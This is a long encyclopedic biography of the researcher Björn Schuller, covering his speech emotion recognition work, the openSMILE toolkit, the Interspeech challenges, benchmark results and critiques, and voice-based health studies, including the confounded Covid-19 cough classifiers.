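# Björn Schuller: his career in speech emotion recognition and affective computing

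## Schuller's education, professorships and honours

Björn Schuller, born in Munich in 1975, is an engineer and computer scientist who builds systems that estimate a speaker's emotions and health from the voice. He holds the Chair of Health Informatics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London. He is also chief scientific officer of audEERING, a voice-analysis company he co-founded in 2012.

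Much of Schuller's work belongs to affective computing, the study and building of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. In speech emotion recognition, which is part of this field, a program estimates which emotion a speaker expresses in a recording from the sound of the voice, the words or both. Computational paralinguistics, the automatic analysis of how people say things, is wider than speech emotion recognition because it also covers personality, age and illness. Schuller and Anton Batliner published a book titled *Computational Paralinguistics* in 2013.

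Some researchers sort emotions into categories such as anger or boredom, while others place them on scales, usually arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant the state is). Anger and joy are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of the valence scale.

### Munich, Paris and Graz, 1999–2012

Schuller earned his diploma, doctorate and habilitation in electrical engineering and information technology at TUM. The university's official profile, *Prof. Dr. Björn Schuller*, dates the diploma to 1999, the doctorate to 2006 and the habilitation to 2012. The habilitation is a German qualification after the doctorate that traditionally entitles a scholar to teach independently and hold a chair.

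Schuller was already studying emotion recognition in his doctoral thesis, *Automatische Emotionserkennung aus sprachlicher und manueller Interaktion* (2006). The title translates as "Automatic Emotion Recognition out of Spoken and Manual Interaction", where manual interaction means the way a user moves a mouse or touches a screen. Manfred K. Lang, who held TUM's chair of human-machine communication, supervised the thesis, and Joachim Hagenauer reviewed it. Schuller submitted it in November 2005 and passed the oral examination in June 2006.

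Schuller explains his motive most clearly in the 2007 book version, *Mensch, Maschine, Emotion*. He asked 39 engineering students who used a computer every day whether they scolded it aloud when something went wrong, and 35 said they regularly did. He argued that if people already treat machines as social partners, the machines should have some social competence, and that the first step is to estimate reliably how the user feels.

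He used two public collections of acted speech, one Danish and one German, and a third of spontaneous speech, in which 51 German schoolchildren talked to a Sony robot dog that a hidden operator steered. He also recorded four collections of his own. In the most varied, 39 people acted out emotions in their own words; in another, ten drivers talked to the controls of a driving simulator.

Software tracked the pitch, loudness and spectrum of the voice through each utterance, then reduced each resulting curve to summary statistics such as its mean and extremes. A search procedure removed the statistics that did not help, and the rest went to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign new ones to a category. On the German recordings, one set of spectral measurements gave 73.8% correct answers when summarised and 59.3% when a model followed them moment by moment. Schuller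 attributed the difference to the moment-by-moment model learning too much about which words the actors were speaking.

His best classifier correctly sorted 88.8% of the German utterances into seven categories, compared with 84.3% for human listeners. On the Danish set, the classifier scored 76.2% and listeners 67.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier. The German listening test used 15 people and only 14 utterances from two actors, while the classifier worked on 488 utterances chosen partly because listeners had found them easy to recognise. The main tests also divided the recordings by utterance rather than by speaker, so the classifier could train on other recordings of the same voice. Schuller cautiously concluded that performance was close to a human's "given ideal conditions". He called recognition from mouse and touchscreen feasible in principle.

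In a side experiment that deserves more attention than the book gives it, ten of the 39 volunteers later sorted their own recordings by emotion and matched the intended label 83.7% of the time. Six other people, sorting strangers' recordings from the same collection, did so 64.7% of the time. So even when emotion is acted, a system learns to reproduce labels that many listeners would not have picked.

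This early work hardly covers health. The book's demonstrations are a speech recogniser, a music search that takes the user's mood into account, and an in-car system. It mentions medicine as an idea from other researchers, alongside call centres that pass angry customers to a human agent.

After his doctorate, Schuller stayed at TUM and led a group on intelligent audio analysis. *Björn Schuller*, a biography posted around 2010 or 2011 by iBUG, a research group at Imperial, lists BMW, Daimler, Siemens and Toyota among the companies that funded his projects. According to the biography, he worked on affective and social signals in speech in 2009–2010 at LIMSI, a laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS in Orsay, near Paris. In 2010 he visited Imperial's Department of Computing to work on recognising behaviour from combined sound and video.

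Schuller's 2012 habilitation broadened his work from speech to sound in general. *Intelligent Audio Analysis*, the book based on it, applies one processing chain to speech, music and everyday noise, from audio data to features to recognition. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Gerhard Rigoll, Lang's successor in the Munich chair, as his habilitation mentor. The habilitation entitled him to teach signal processing and machine intelligence, according to an author biography on the research repository figshare. Also in 2012, he worked as a researcher at Joanneum Research in Graz, Austria.

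### Overlapping professorships

Since 2013, Schuller has worked in two countries at once. Imperial College London appointed him Lecturer in Machine Learning that year, Reader (a rank just below professor) in 2015 and Professor of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Some biographies call the first post a senior lectureship, but "lecturer" is the safer version because it comes from Imperial, his employer.

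At Imperial he leads GLAM, the Group on Language, Audio & Music. The group describes its fields as spoken and written language processing, audio processing and music information retrieval (finding and analysing music by its content). He has kept his post there, and Imperial College London's page *Professor Bjoern Schuller* still listed him as Professor of Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Computing in September 2026.

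Schuller has held chairs at three German universities, the last two in health-related fields. At the University of Passau, he headed the Chair of Sensor Systems in 2013, then held a full professorship and the Chair of Complex and Intelligent Systems from 2014 to 2017. In 2017 he moved to the University of Augsburg as Chair of Embedded Intelligence for Health Care and Wellbeing, where "embedded" refers to AI that runs inside everyday devices. Since 2023 he has held TUM's health informatics chair, which belongs to the School of Medicine and Health and has its office at the university hospital.

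Sources disagree about when Schuller's professorship at the University of Augsburg ended. TUM gives 2023, the year it appointed him, but Augsburg still listed him as the chair's professor in April 2024, and online biographies described the post as current as late as November 2026. TUM's date is more convincing. The Augsburg page appears to be outdated, since Xin Jing, whom it lists as a member of the Augsburg team, is now listed as a doctoral student in Schuller's Munich group.

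According to *CHI*, the home page of Schuller's new chair at TUM, the chair records and interprets biosignals such as those from the heart, metabolism and nervous system. Speech is one of several inputs, along with faces, gestures and movement. The chair aims to monitor people in everyday life as well as in the clinic. Since June 2026, Schuller has also been a co-investigator on a TUM project about the potential and risks of using AI to support people in a suicidal crisis.

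Schuller's work has moved from making computers easier to talk to, through many kinds of audio analysis, to medicine, but he has kept his earlier interests. The 2026 publications listed on *Research Group Björn Schuller*, a page of the Munich Center for Machine Learning, include studies of speech in heart failure and in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves. Others cover birdsong, hearing aids and the detection of machine-generated music.

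### The iHEARu grant

In 2013 Schuller won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which awards these grants to early-career researchers for projects of their own design. His project was *Intelligent systems' Holistic Evolving Analysis of Real-life Universal speaker characteristics*, or iHEARu. Its funding entry lists €1,498,200 for January 2014 to December 2018 and gives TUM's address. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists Passau as the host, which is consistent with his move there.

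Existing systems mostly estimated one characteristic of a speaker at a time, such as age or emotion, without accounting for the other, although both affect the voice. Schuller proposed to estimate many characteristics together, namely age, height, personality, and physical and mental state. Training such a system takes a great deal of labelled speech, and little was available. He therefore planned to collect recordings from public sources such as social media, have volunteers label them online and use software for part of the labelling.

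CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists the project's results. The team released three open-source toolkits for computing features from recordings and built several collections of labelled speech. It also made a multiplayer web game, iHEARu-PLAY, in which players supply and label recordings. To save human effort, the researchers combined a technique in which the program selects the samples most worth a person's time with one in which it learns from unlabelled speech. The summary describes the gains in robustness as "significant" but gives no accuracy figures, so it documents the tools and data better than the project's progress toward the universal analysis it had promised.

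### Fellowships and offices

In 2015 the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, named Schuller one of 40 outstanding scientists under 40, an award for promise. Professional societies later gave him fellowships, each with a citation for specific work.

The IEEE, the international engineers' institute, made Schuller a fellow in 2018 "for contributions to Computer Audition", according to Imperial GLAM's *Awards*. Computer audition is the machine analysis of sound of any kind. Fellow is the highest grade of IEEE membership, and colleagues nominate the candidates, according to EASE's *Prof. Dr. Tanja Schultz among newly elevated IEEE Fellow Class of 2020*, a notice about another speech researcher. The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) made him a fellow in 2020, citing computational paralinguistics and "research and leadership in the speech processing community".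 ISCA asks for at least five years of membership and ten of experience. It considers service to the association as well as scientific work, so the leadership named in his citation could count towards his election. By then he had been organising research competitions in the field for a decade.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, elected Schuller to its 2023 class of fellows for contributions to "computer audition, affective computing, and health informatics" (bibliographic index entry, *Björn W. Schuller*). The election was announced in January 2024 (MCML, *#schuller*). This third citation shows how far his work had moved, since neither of the earlier two mentioned health.

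Imperial's biography also lists an undated fellowship of the British Computer Society. It describes him as President-Emeritus, not a fellow, of the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), the field's learned society. The AAAC, formerly the HUMAINE Association, is a charity registered in Britain. Schuller was its president from 2013 to 2015, according to the Lithuanian news site L24.

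Schuller was also editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a leading journal in his specialism, for some years. An editor-in-chief oversees peer review and makes the final decision on which papers appear. The exact dates of his tenure are unclear. He wrote an editorial titled "Changes and Continuance" in 2016, which suggests he was new to the post, and another in the first issue of 2019. By that summer, KIT's *Kurzbiografie* (2019), a speaker's biography from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, referred to the post in the past tense, so he probably handed over around the start of 2019.

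An undated Imperial biography lists Schuller as field chief editor of *Frontiers in Digital Health*, in charge of the whole journal and its section editors. The biography mentions recent work on the Covid-19 cough, so it dates from the pandemic years and does not establish that he still has the job in 2026. He still holds the two professorships in 2026, but his AAAC presidency and IEEE editorship are over.

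### What the publication counts measure

Schuller's output is very large, and biographies tend to mention it first. The counts below come from different dates and databases, so they show the trend but are unreliable for exact comparison. The h-index reflects both how much a researcher publishes and how often that work is cited. A researcher has an h-index of 73 when 73 of their papers have at least 73 citations each.

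| When | Publications | Citations | h-index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010–11 | more than 180 | more than 1,000 | 17 | iBUG |
| Between 2015 and 2017 | more than 500 | more than 12,230 | 53 | L24 |
| 2019 | more than 800 | more than 24,000 | 73 | KIT |
| April 2024 | at least 994 | not given | not given | *Björn W. Schuller* |

By November 2026 Google Scholar's citation count had passed 90,000.

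Schuller published nearly a thousand papers between 2001 and early 2024, more than 40 a year. Nobody runs that many studies personally, and the author lists show fairly clearly how the work is divided. MCML lists 42 works that he wrote or co-wrote for January to November 2026, including preprints and an editorial. He is the first author of one, a paper on how large general-purpose models have changed affective computing. He is the last author of 32, a position that in this kind of research usually goes to the senior scientist who leads the group or supervises the work.

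A last author may have had the central idea, found the money and rewritten the draft, or may have done much less. Readers can't tell which from the author's position or from a citation total, which credits every co-author in full. Researchers also cite papers for different reasons. Schuller is a co-author of openSMILE, a widely used program for extracting features from audio, and of the papers that describe the competitions' datasets. Researchers who use the program or the data will normally cite the paper, whether or not they accept any of his conclusions about emotion. The 90,000 citations are good evidence that other people build on what he and his co-authors have made, but they give little indication of which part was his and don't show whether the systems recognise emotion correctly.

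## How his speech emotion tools work and how well they perform

### openSMILE

openSMILE is a program that turns a recording of speech or music into a list of numbers, from which a classifier can then learn. Schuller, Florian Eyben and Martin Wöllmer began it at TUM in 2008 for SEMAINE, an EU project to build a virtual character with some emotional and social intelligence. They presented it at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2010. In 2025 their paper won the Test of Time award of SIGMM, the ACM's multimedia group, according to MCML's *Björn Schuller Receives SIGMM Test of Time Paper Award* (2025). The award is for lasting influence, and for years openSMILE supplied standard features for the field's competitions.

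*The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) describes a small set of features. openSMILE first cuts the signal into frames a few hundredths of a second long, so short that the voice hardly changes within one. It then computes 16 values for each frame. The first is the energy, which corresponds roughly to loudness, and the second is the pitch. The third is how often the waveform crosses zero, which happens often in hissing sounds such as "s". The fourth is the ratio of the regular part of the sound to the noise, which is low for a hoarse or breathy voice. The other twelve, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, describe how the energy is spread over low and high frequencies. openSMILE also computes how fast each value is changing, which gives 32 curves over the utterance.

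Longer utterances have more frames, but the classifier needs lists of equal length. openSMILE therefore reduces each curve to 12 statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, two measures of the distribution's shape, the maximum and minimum, their positions, the range, and the slope, offset and error of the best-fitting straight line. With 32 curves, that gives 384 numbers for an utterance of any length.

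The list then goes to a classifier. Schuller and his co-authors used a support vector machine, which treats each list as a point in 384-dimensional space and finds the boundary that best separates, say, angry points from neutral ones.

In Schuller's thesis, summaries beat moment-by-moment models by more than 14 percentage points on acted German speech, even though summarising discards most of the order of events. On the spontaneous speech of the 2009 challenge, the advantage shrank to about two points.

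### The 2009 challenge and its successors

Until 2009, researchers could hardly tell whose emotion recogniser was better. Most teams tested on their own recordings, and many split them at random into training and test sets without publishing the split, so nobody else could repeat the experiment. The same speakers often appeared in both sets.

Schuller, Stefan Steidl and Anton Batliner set up the first open competition in the field at Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech. Every team received the same recordings, divided into the same training and test sets, but no labels for the test set. A team could upload its predictions up to 25 times and get the scores back. The organisers published baseline results and did not compete.

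The recordings were the robot-dog ones from Schuller's thesis. The children, aged 10 to 13, believed the dog responded to their commands, but the hidden operator took it through a fixed series of actions and sometimes had it disobey to provoke a reaction. The system was trained on recordings of the 26 children from one school and tested on those of the 25 from another, so both the voices and the room in the test were new to it.

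Five advanced students of linguistics labelled every word, and a label counted when at least three of them agreed. The organisers then grouped the words into 18,216 short chunks and set two tasks. The easier task was to separate negative states from everything else. The harder one was to classify each chunk as anger, emphatic, neutral, positive or rest, a leftover class.

These classes are broader than they sound. A majority of raters labelled only 84 of the 48,401 words as angry, and the anger class also includes 225 words labelled as irritated and 310 as reprimanding. The positive class is mostly "motherese", the tone adults use with babies, which these children used with the dog.

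Because neutral speech was so common, the organisers ranked entries by unweighted average recall (UAR). Recall is the share of a class that a system labels correctly, and UAR is the average of the recalls for all classes. If a test has 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones, a system that always answers "neutral" is right 90% of the time. But its recall is 100% for neutral and 0% for angry, so its UAR is 50%, the same as guessing. In the challenge's two-class task, a system that always gave the most common answer would have been 70.1% accurate, compared with 65.5% for the best baseline. By UAR, the baseline was ahead, with 67.7% against 50%.

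The winning teams improved on the baseline by a few points. Dumouchel, Dehak and colleagues (2009) combined three systems in *Cepstral and Long-Term Features for Emotion Recognition* and gained 2.6 points on the two-class task. Another team came within 0.1 points of the best five-class score by breaking the decision into a series of easier ones.

| System | UAR, two classes | UAR, five classes |
|---|---|---|
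| Guessing | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 2009 baseline | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 2009 winners | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| Best 2009 entries combined | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Best networks in the replication study | 71.7% | 45.4% |

These scores are low compared with the 88.8% that Schuller's thesis reported for acted German speech, partly because Schuller and colleagues kept every chunk, including the unclear ones. Earlier work on the same children used four classes and only the words on which most raters agreed, and UAR was above 65%. With only the most typical examples, it came close to 80%. A researcher could therefore add about 15 points by choosing easier material, without improving the system, so accuracy figures in this field are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers left out.

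The competition became a series that ran for 14 years after the original challenge. In 2010 the tasks were to estimate a speaker's age, gender and level of interest (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2010, *The INTERSPEECH 2010 Paralinguistic Challenge*). From 2013 the series was called the Computational Paralinguistics Challenge, or ComParE. *Affective and behavioural computing* (Schuller, Weninger and colleagues, 2019) reviews the first ComParE and the Interspeech challenges before it. In *Avec 2011*, Schuller, Valstar and colleagues (2011) introduced a parallel competition that used video as well as sound, and it added physiological signals in 2015. Later competitions include MuSe and the Odyssey 2024 speech emotion challenge.

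Each of these shows which method was best in its year, but the data and tasks kept changing, so the series can't show how much the field has improved. Researchers largely stopped using the robot-dog recordings and moved to other collections, some of them smaller and acted.

### From hand-designed features to pretrained networks

For some years after 2009, researchers improved speech emotion recognition mainly by finding better features. The openSMILE sets grew larger, while some researchers looked for small sets that experts could interpret. After 2012, others turned recordings into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and fed them to neural networks trained on photographs. In 2016, Trigeorgis, Schuller and others published *Adieu Features?*, in which a network learned its own features from the raw waveform.

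Since about 2020 most researchers have started from a pretrained transformer, a kind of neural network that relates each part of a sequence to all the others. The best-known speech versions are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Their developers hide stretches of a recording and train the network to identify what is missing. This training needs no emotion labels, so they can use enormous amounts of speech. Other researchers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a small labelled collection.

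Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this method thoroughly in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022; journal version 2023). Six of the seven authors, including Schuller, worked for audEERING. One of their best networks had learned from 63,000 hours of unlabelled English speech. They fine-tuned it on 62 hours of podcasts that raters had scored for arousal, valence and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds).

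UAR does not suit such ratings, because they are points on a scale. Researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) instead:

CCC = 2rst / (s² + t² + (m − n)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and the reference ratings, s and t are their standard deviations, and m and n are their means. If a system's predictions are always exactly one point above the raters' scores, the correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67, when both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A system that gives every clip the same score has a CCC of 0.

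Systems that work from sound had long been weak at predicting valence. On the podcasts, the best earlier audio-only CCC for valence was 0.377, or 0.627 for a network that had learned from a second system with access to the text. Wagner and colleagues reached 0.638 from audio alone. For arousal they got 0.745, the same as an earlier system without a transformer.

To find out why only valence had improved, they had a speech synthesiser read out transcripts of the podcasts, which removed the speakers' tone of voice but kept the words. The two best networks still reached a valence CCC of 0.465 and 0.426, while an older kind of network that had not been pretrained fell to about zero. The transformers had evidently been using the speakers' words as well as their tone of voice.

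Relying on the words is no drawback for many uses, since listeners use them too, but it weakens the claim that such a system measures emotion in the voice independently of language. The networks pretrained on many languages did worse on these English recordings. Results also varied by person, and for at least one speaker every network performed poorly on all three scales.

### How much has improved since 2009

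In 2024 Schuller and several colleagues went back to the robot-dog recordings with modern methods. *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues, 2024) found that most networks scored near or below the baseline of 15 years earlier. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller then extended the work to the podcasts. *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* published their replication study in April 2026, but the figures here come from their August 2025 preprint, *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*.

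The researchers trained 43 audio models, from small networks fed with openSMILE features to large transformers. They used the same training settings for every model at first, then tried other settings on the five best for each task. On the robot-dog recordings, the best results were 71.7% for two classes and 45.4% for five, about half a point and one and a half points above the combined entries of 2009. These gains slightly overstate the new networks' advantage, because the researchers picked the best settings by looking at test scores and had more attempts than the 25 that each team got in 2009. A 2019 paper with Schuller among its authors had already reported 45.4% on the five-class task.

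On the podcast test, which had four emotion categories and 20,845 clips, transformers did improve the results. After tuning, a large HuBERT network reached 62.4%, compared with 53.1% for the best model that was not a transformer. The network that Wagner and colleagues had released scored highest, at 65.0%, but it had an advantage because they had already fine-tuned it on an earlier release of the same podcasts.

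Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's score and its year or size, but this is weak evidence about whether newer designs are better, because it counts failed training runs as poor models. Ten of the 43 models scored exactly 25% on the podcasts, the same as guessing. Several of those ten were fairly recent transformers that Wagner and colleagues had trained successfully on the same collection. Triantafyllopoulos's team suspects that its fixed training recipe made some of these networks learn too fast.

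The more cautious conclusion of Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2026) holds up well. In the abstract of the published version, they describe diminishing returns and a plateau after transformers arrived, and ask researchers to tune the older methods properly before claiming to beat them. Schuller deserves credit for co-writing this, since he had helped introduce so many of the field's new methods.

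Several other results show what the systems still lack. Llama 2, a language model that saw only automatic transcripts of the podcasts, scored 56.4%, more than any audio model that was not a transformer. City noise as loud as the speech cut the best untuned audio model from 60.9% to 54.6%. The transformers' internal values also reflected a speaker's average pitch very well but the variation in pitch poorly, although variation matters for emotion and openSMILE has computed it since 2009. (The researchers averaged those internal values over time before checking, which may have hidden some of the variation.)

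The study left out large models that take in both sound and text and answer in words, because few were available when the experiments began. Its results are therefore of little use in judging the newest kind of system.

### General-purpose models

Foundation models may make specialised emotion recognisers unnecessary. Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) tested this for images and text in *Affective computing has changed*. In their "zero-shot" tests, the models got instructions but no labelled examples to train on. They chose from six basic emotions plus neutral, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

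The general-purpose models had clearly learned something about emotion without special training, but they performed worse than specialized models. LLaVA 1.5 was 39.3% accurate on photographs of faces, compared with 43.9% for a network built for facial emotion. On Reddit comments, GPT-3.5 had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 47.7% and GPT-4 had 47.0%, while a smaller language model trained on comments from the same collection reached 62.8%.

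The researchers also had models produce emotional material. An image generator made 3,900 faces, and three language models rewrote 122 neutral sentences to express each of the six emotions. Other models then judged whether the faces and sentences conveyed the intended emotion. The network used for the faces recognised it in 35.0% of the photorealistic ones and 57.5% of those in the style of a 3D cartoon. These two figures are very weak evidence of how well the generator expressed emotion, because the same network got fewer than half of the real photographs right.

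Schuller and his co-authors reviewed the available speech models but ran no experiment, because they found none they could fairly test. They headed that part of the paper "The speech modality has (not yet) changed". The journal received the paper in October 2024 and published it in January 2026, so both this conclusion and the scores describe models that were old by then.

The authors acknowledge that foundation models are hard to evaluate, because companies train them on vast amounts of material from the internet and outsiders usually can't check whether it included the test data. They compare current testing to a shell game, in which people shuffle tools and approaches until something looks convincing. They also admit that they assumed the generated faces and sentences expressed whatever emotion the instructions had asked for, and they plan to have people check.

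A model can also score well by using a shortcut, such as whether teeth are visible. For *Reading Smiles* (2025), Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos, Schuller and colleagues marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 photographs of faces, 500 for each emotion. Teeth showed in 378 of the happy faces and 112 of the neutral ones. GPT-4o, the best of the ten general-purpose models, had a UAR of 56% when teeth were visible and 45% when they were not. The specialised network's UAR dropped from 46% to 39%.

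This fits the idea that the models use teeth as a proxy for emotion, but does not prove it. The two groups contain different photographs, and people who show their teeth may be making stronger expressions. A better test would hide or add teeth in the same photograph.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to describe each face and rate its valence and arousal. Raised eyebrows were more strongly associated with high valence than any other feature, and much more strongly than visible teeth. However, the prompt included a sample answer that described a happy face with raised eyebrows and visible teeth and rated its valence at 0.85. This sample may have caused part of the pattern.

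### Perceived and felt emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues raised a more basic objection, which would apply even to a system that took no shortcuts. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argued that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what a person feels. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they do something else, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. How people express an emotion also varies with the situation and the culture. If they are right, detecting a scowl is not enough to detect anger. The review deals with faces, so it applies directly to *Reading Smiles* and only by analogy to the voice.

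These benchmarks can't resolve the objection, because most of them don't measure what anyone felt. Five students judged what the children's words expressed, and other raters judged the podcasts, photographs and Reddit comments. The main exception is acted collections, where the label is usually the emotion the actor was supposed to play. A UAR of 65% on the podcasts therefore means that the system matched the raters' label 65% of the time, averaged over the four categories.

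Schuller and his co-authors accept this. In 2009 they wrote that emotion has "no simple and unequivocal ground truth". In *Affective computing has changed*, Schuller and colleagues explain that the field turned to perceived emotion because people's reports of their own inner state are subjective. Rating perceived emotion takes several raters per recording, which is expensive, but others can at least check the ratings. They also want tests on subtler states than the six basic emotions.

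Interpreting the scores as perceived emotion gives them a clear meaning and is enough for some purposes, such as helping a speaker practising a talk learn how she comes across. It doesn't help users who want to know how someone really feels, which the name "emotion recognition" encourages them to expect. A side experiment in Schuller's thesis suggests that the gap between perceived and felt emotion could be large. Strangers recognised the intended emotion much less often than the speakers themselves did, even though the speakers were acting.

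Listeners also disagree with one another. Fewer than three of the five raters agreed on a label for 4,707 of the words spoken to the robot dog, nearly a tenth of the total. The replication study's podcast test leaves out clips on which raters could not agree, so its scores apply only to speech that people find fairly easy to judge.

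## What his studies of voice and health found

### Games and robots for autistic children

Years before he joined a medical school, Schuller coordinated ASC-Inclusion, an EU project that built a computer game for children with an autism spectrum condition. The game was designed to teach them to tell what other people are feeling, which many autistic children find hard.

*Gaming Platforms for People with ASD* describes a virtual jungle research camp for children aged 5 to 10, with animated characters and rewards. Its 47 interactive lessons explained emotions and gave hints for recognising them from the face, the tone of voice and the body. Children also practised expressing emotions, while software analysed their voices and movements through the computer's microphone and webcam.

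Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues tested the game, under the name Emotiplay, in a randomised trial in Israel and Sweden. The trial, described in the systematic review *Therapeutic and Preventive Use of Video Games in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, had 83 autistic children aged 6 to 9. For eight weeks, 43 of them played at home for at least two hours a week, while the other 40 stayed on a waiting list and had their usual care. The players improved significantly at recognising emotions, including from body language, and their parents reported that they got on better socially.

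Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the game helped. But the children on the waiting list had no other game to play, so some of the gain could come from extra attention. The parents who reported progress also knew their child had been playing. The trial compared the whole game with no game, so it can't show whether the automatic voice analysis contributed anything.

More recently, Schuller has worked on therapy in which a robot plays or practises with an autistic child. He and eight co-authors wrote *Guidelines for Emotion Recognition in Robot-Supported Interventions in Autism*, which MCML lists for June 2026. A robot that detected a child becoming upset could slow down or stop. But emotion recognisers learn from raters' labels, and raters may misread children who express their feelings in unusual ways. Therapists and engineers can follow guidelines, but they need a trial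 like Emotiplay's to find out whether children benefit.

### Why a voice might carry signs of disease

Much of Schuller's other health research aims to detect illness through vocal biomarkers, which are measurable properties of the voice that indicate a disease or its severity.

To speak, a person pushes air out of the lungs, makes the vocal folds vibrate and shapes the sound with the tongue, lips and jaw. Illness can interfere at any of these points. Someone short of breath pauses more often, swollen vocal folds vibrate differently, and a disease of the motor nerves can slur the consonants. Mood also affects speech. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a review from October 2026, covers 56 studies of depression. The researchers most often found slower and quieter speech, more or longer pauses, and a lower or flatter pitch, though not in every study.

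None of these signs belongs to a single disease. A tired person also speaks slowly, and a smoker also coughs.

To test a vocal biomarker, researchers recruit people whose diagnosis they know from another source, such as a laboratory test. Everyone performs the same task, perhaps reading a sentence or coughing. As in emotion recognition, the researchers then train a classifier on recordings of some of the people and test it on the rest.

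Studies of voice and health often report their results as an area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

A laboratory test is a much more reliable label than five students' opinions about a child's tone of voice. But a high AUC only shows that the system can tell the two groups of volunteers apart, and they may differ in more than the disease. A confounder, which is a factor linked to both the recording and the diagnosis, can make a system appear to detect the disease. Confounders were a serious problem in Covid-19 research.

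### Covid-19

In *COVID-19 and Computer Audition* (2021), Schuller and his co-authors described what audio analysis could contribute during the pandemic. They thought it could let almost anyone check themselves anywhere, in real time, though they did not expect it to compete with professional tests. They also suggested estimating a person's risk of dying from the age, gender and state of health audible in the voice, and warning users about people speaking nearby.

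They acknowledged that there was little evidence, and knew of no study that had systematically compared Covid-19 patients with a varied control group that included people with colds or flu. Schuller had a commercial interest in the question through audEERING.

Other researchers were already building detectors. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) used coughs collected from 5,320 people through a website in April and May 2020. They hypothesized that a forced cough into a phone would be enough to identify infected people, even those without symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting COVID-19*, a review with searches up to August 2021, included 24 studies and eight apps.

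Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) report in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* that by July 2022 there were 93 papers reporting evidence that audio could identify COVID-19 infection. In 44 of them, the score, usually an AUC, was above 0.90.

Scores like that can result entirely from how participants were recruited. Suppose 100 infected and 100 uninfected people volunteer for a study. Most of the infected people took a test because they felt ill, so 90 of them have symptoms. The uninfected people mostly come from a routine survey, and only 10 have symptoms. Suppose also that a program detects symptoms perfectly from people's voices but can't detect the virus itself, and it labels everyone with symptoms as infected.

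| Recruitment (invented numbers) | Infected, with symptoms | Infected, no symptoms | Uninfected, with symptoms | Uninfected, no symptoms | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly through symptoms | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Equal symptoms in both groups | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The program correctly classifies 180 of the 200 people in the first set of volunteers, so it looks like an excellent Covid-19 test. In the second set, the same program classifies only 100 correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin.

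Schuller and 24 co-authors looked for this effect in the UK study that Coppock led, which was part of the government's pandemic response. Between March 2021 and March 2022 they invited volunteers from NHS Test and Trace, which mostly tested people who had reported symptoms, and from REACT, a survey that tested random samples of people in England.

After quality checks, the study had 67,842 participants with PCR results, of whom 23,514 were positive and 44,328 negative. Each participant coughed once, coughed three times in a row, breathed out sharply and read aloud "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

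The imbalance was similar to the one in the invented example. About 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms would therefore have reached an AUC of 0.85 in this sample, without any recording.

Coppock and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and tried three kinds of classifier. The best was a transformer that took audio of the sentence as input. When they divided the volunteers into training and test sets at random, as earlier researchers had done, its AUC was 0.846, almost the same as the AUC for the yes-or-no question.

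They then built a matched test set, pairing each infected person with an uninfected person of the same gender and age band, from the same recruitment source and with the same main symptoms. On this set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, the AUC fell to 0.619. The two figures come from different training sets, but the system that scored 0.619 here scored 0.800 on an unmatched test. A classifier using openSMILE features dropped from 0.796 to 0.596. On matched volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021, the transformer scored about the same as before, 0.621.

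The figure of 0.619 shows roughly how much a recording adds once the symptoms are known. It is not the "true" accuracy of the audio test, because Covid-19 does cause coughs, and matching on symptoms removes that real connection along with the false one. Even what the recording adds may have little to do with the virus, since the classifier could have picked up background noise or unreported symptoms. The researchers made two exploratory checks for such influences, and the results suggested them but were inconclusive.

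To compare the methods under realistic conditions, the researchers selected test participants to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. The audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, while a simple program that used only symptoms and personal details such as age and gender had an AUC of 0.757. The gap was wider on another team's recordings, with 0.68 for audio and 0.81 for symptoms.

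The paper's title slightly overstates the negative result. When the researchers added the audio score to the symptom program, its AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.787, a small but statistically significant gain. They then weighed the infections each test would prevent against the burden of isolating people needlessly. Whether the combination or symptoms alone did better depended on how common the virus was and how burdensome isolation was. Audio might also be useful where people have a reason to lie about their symptoms, or where nobody can ask them.

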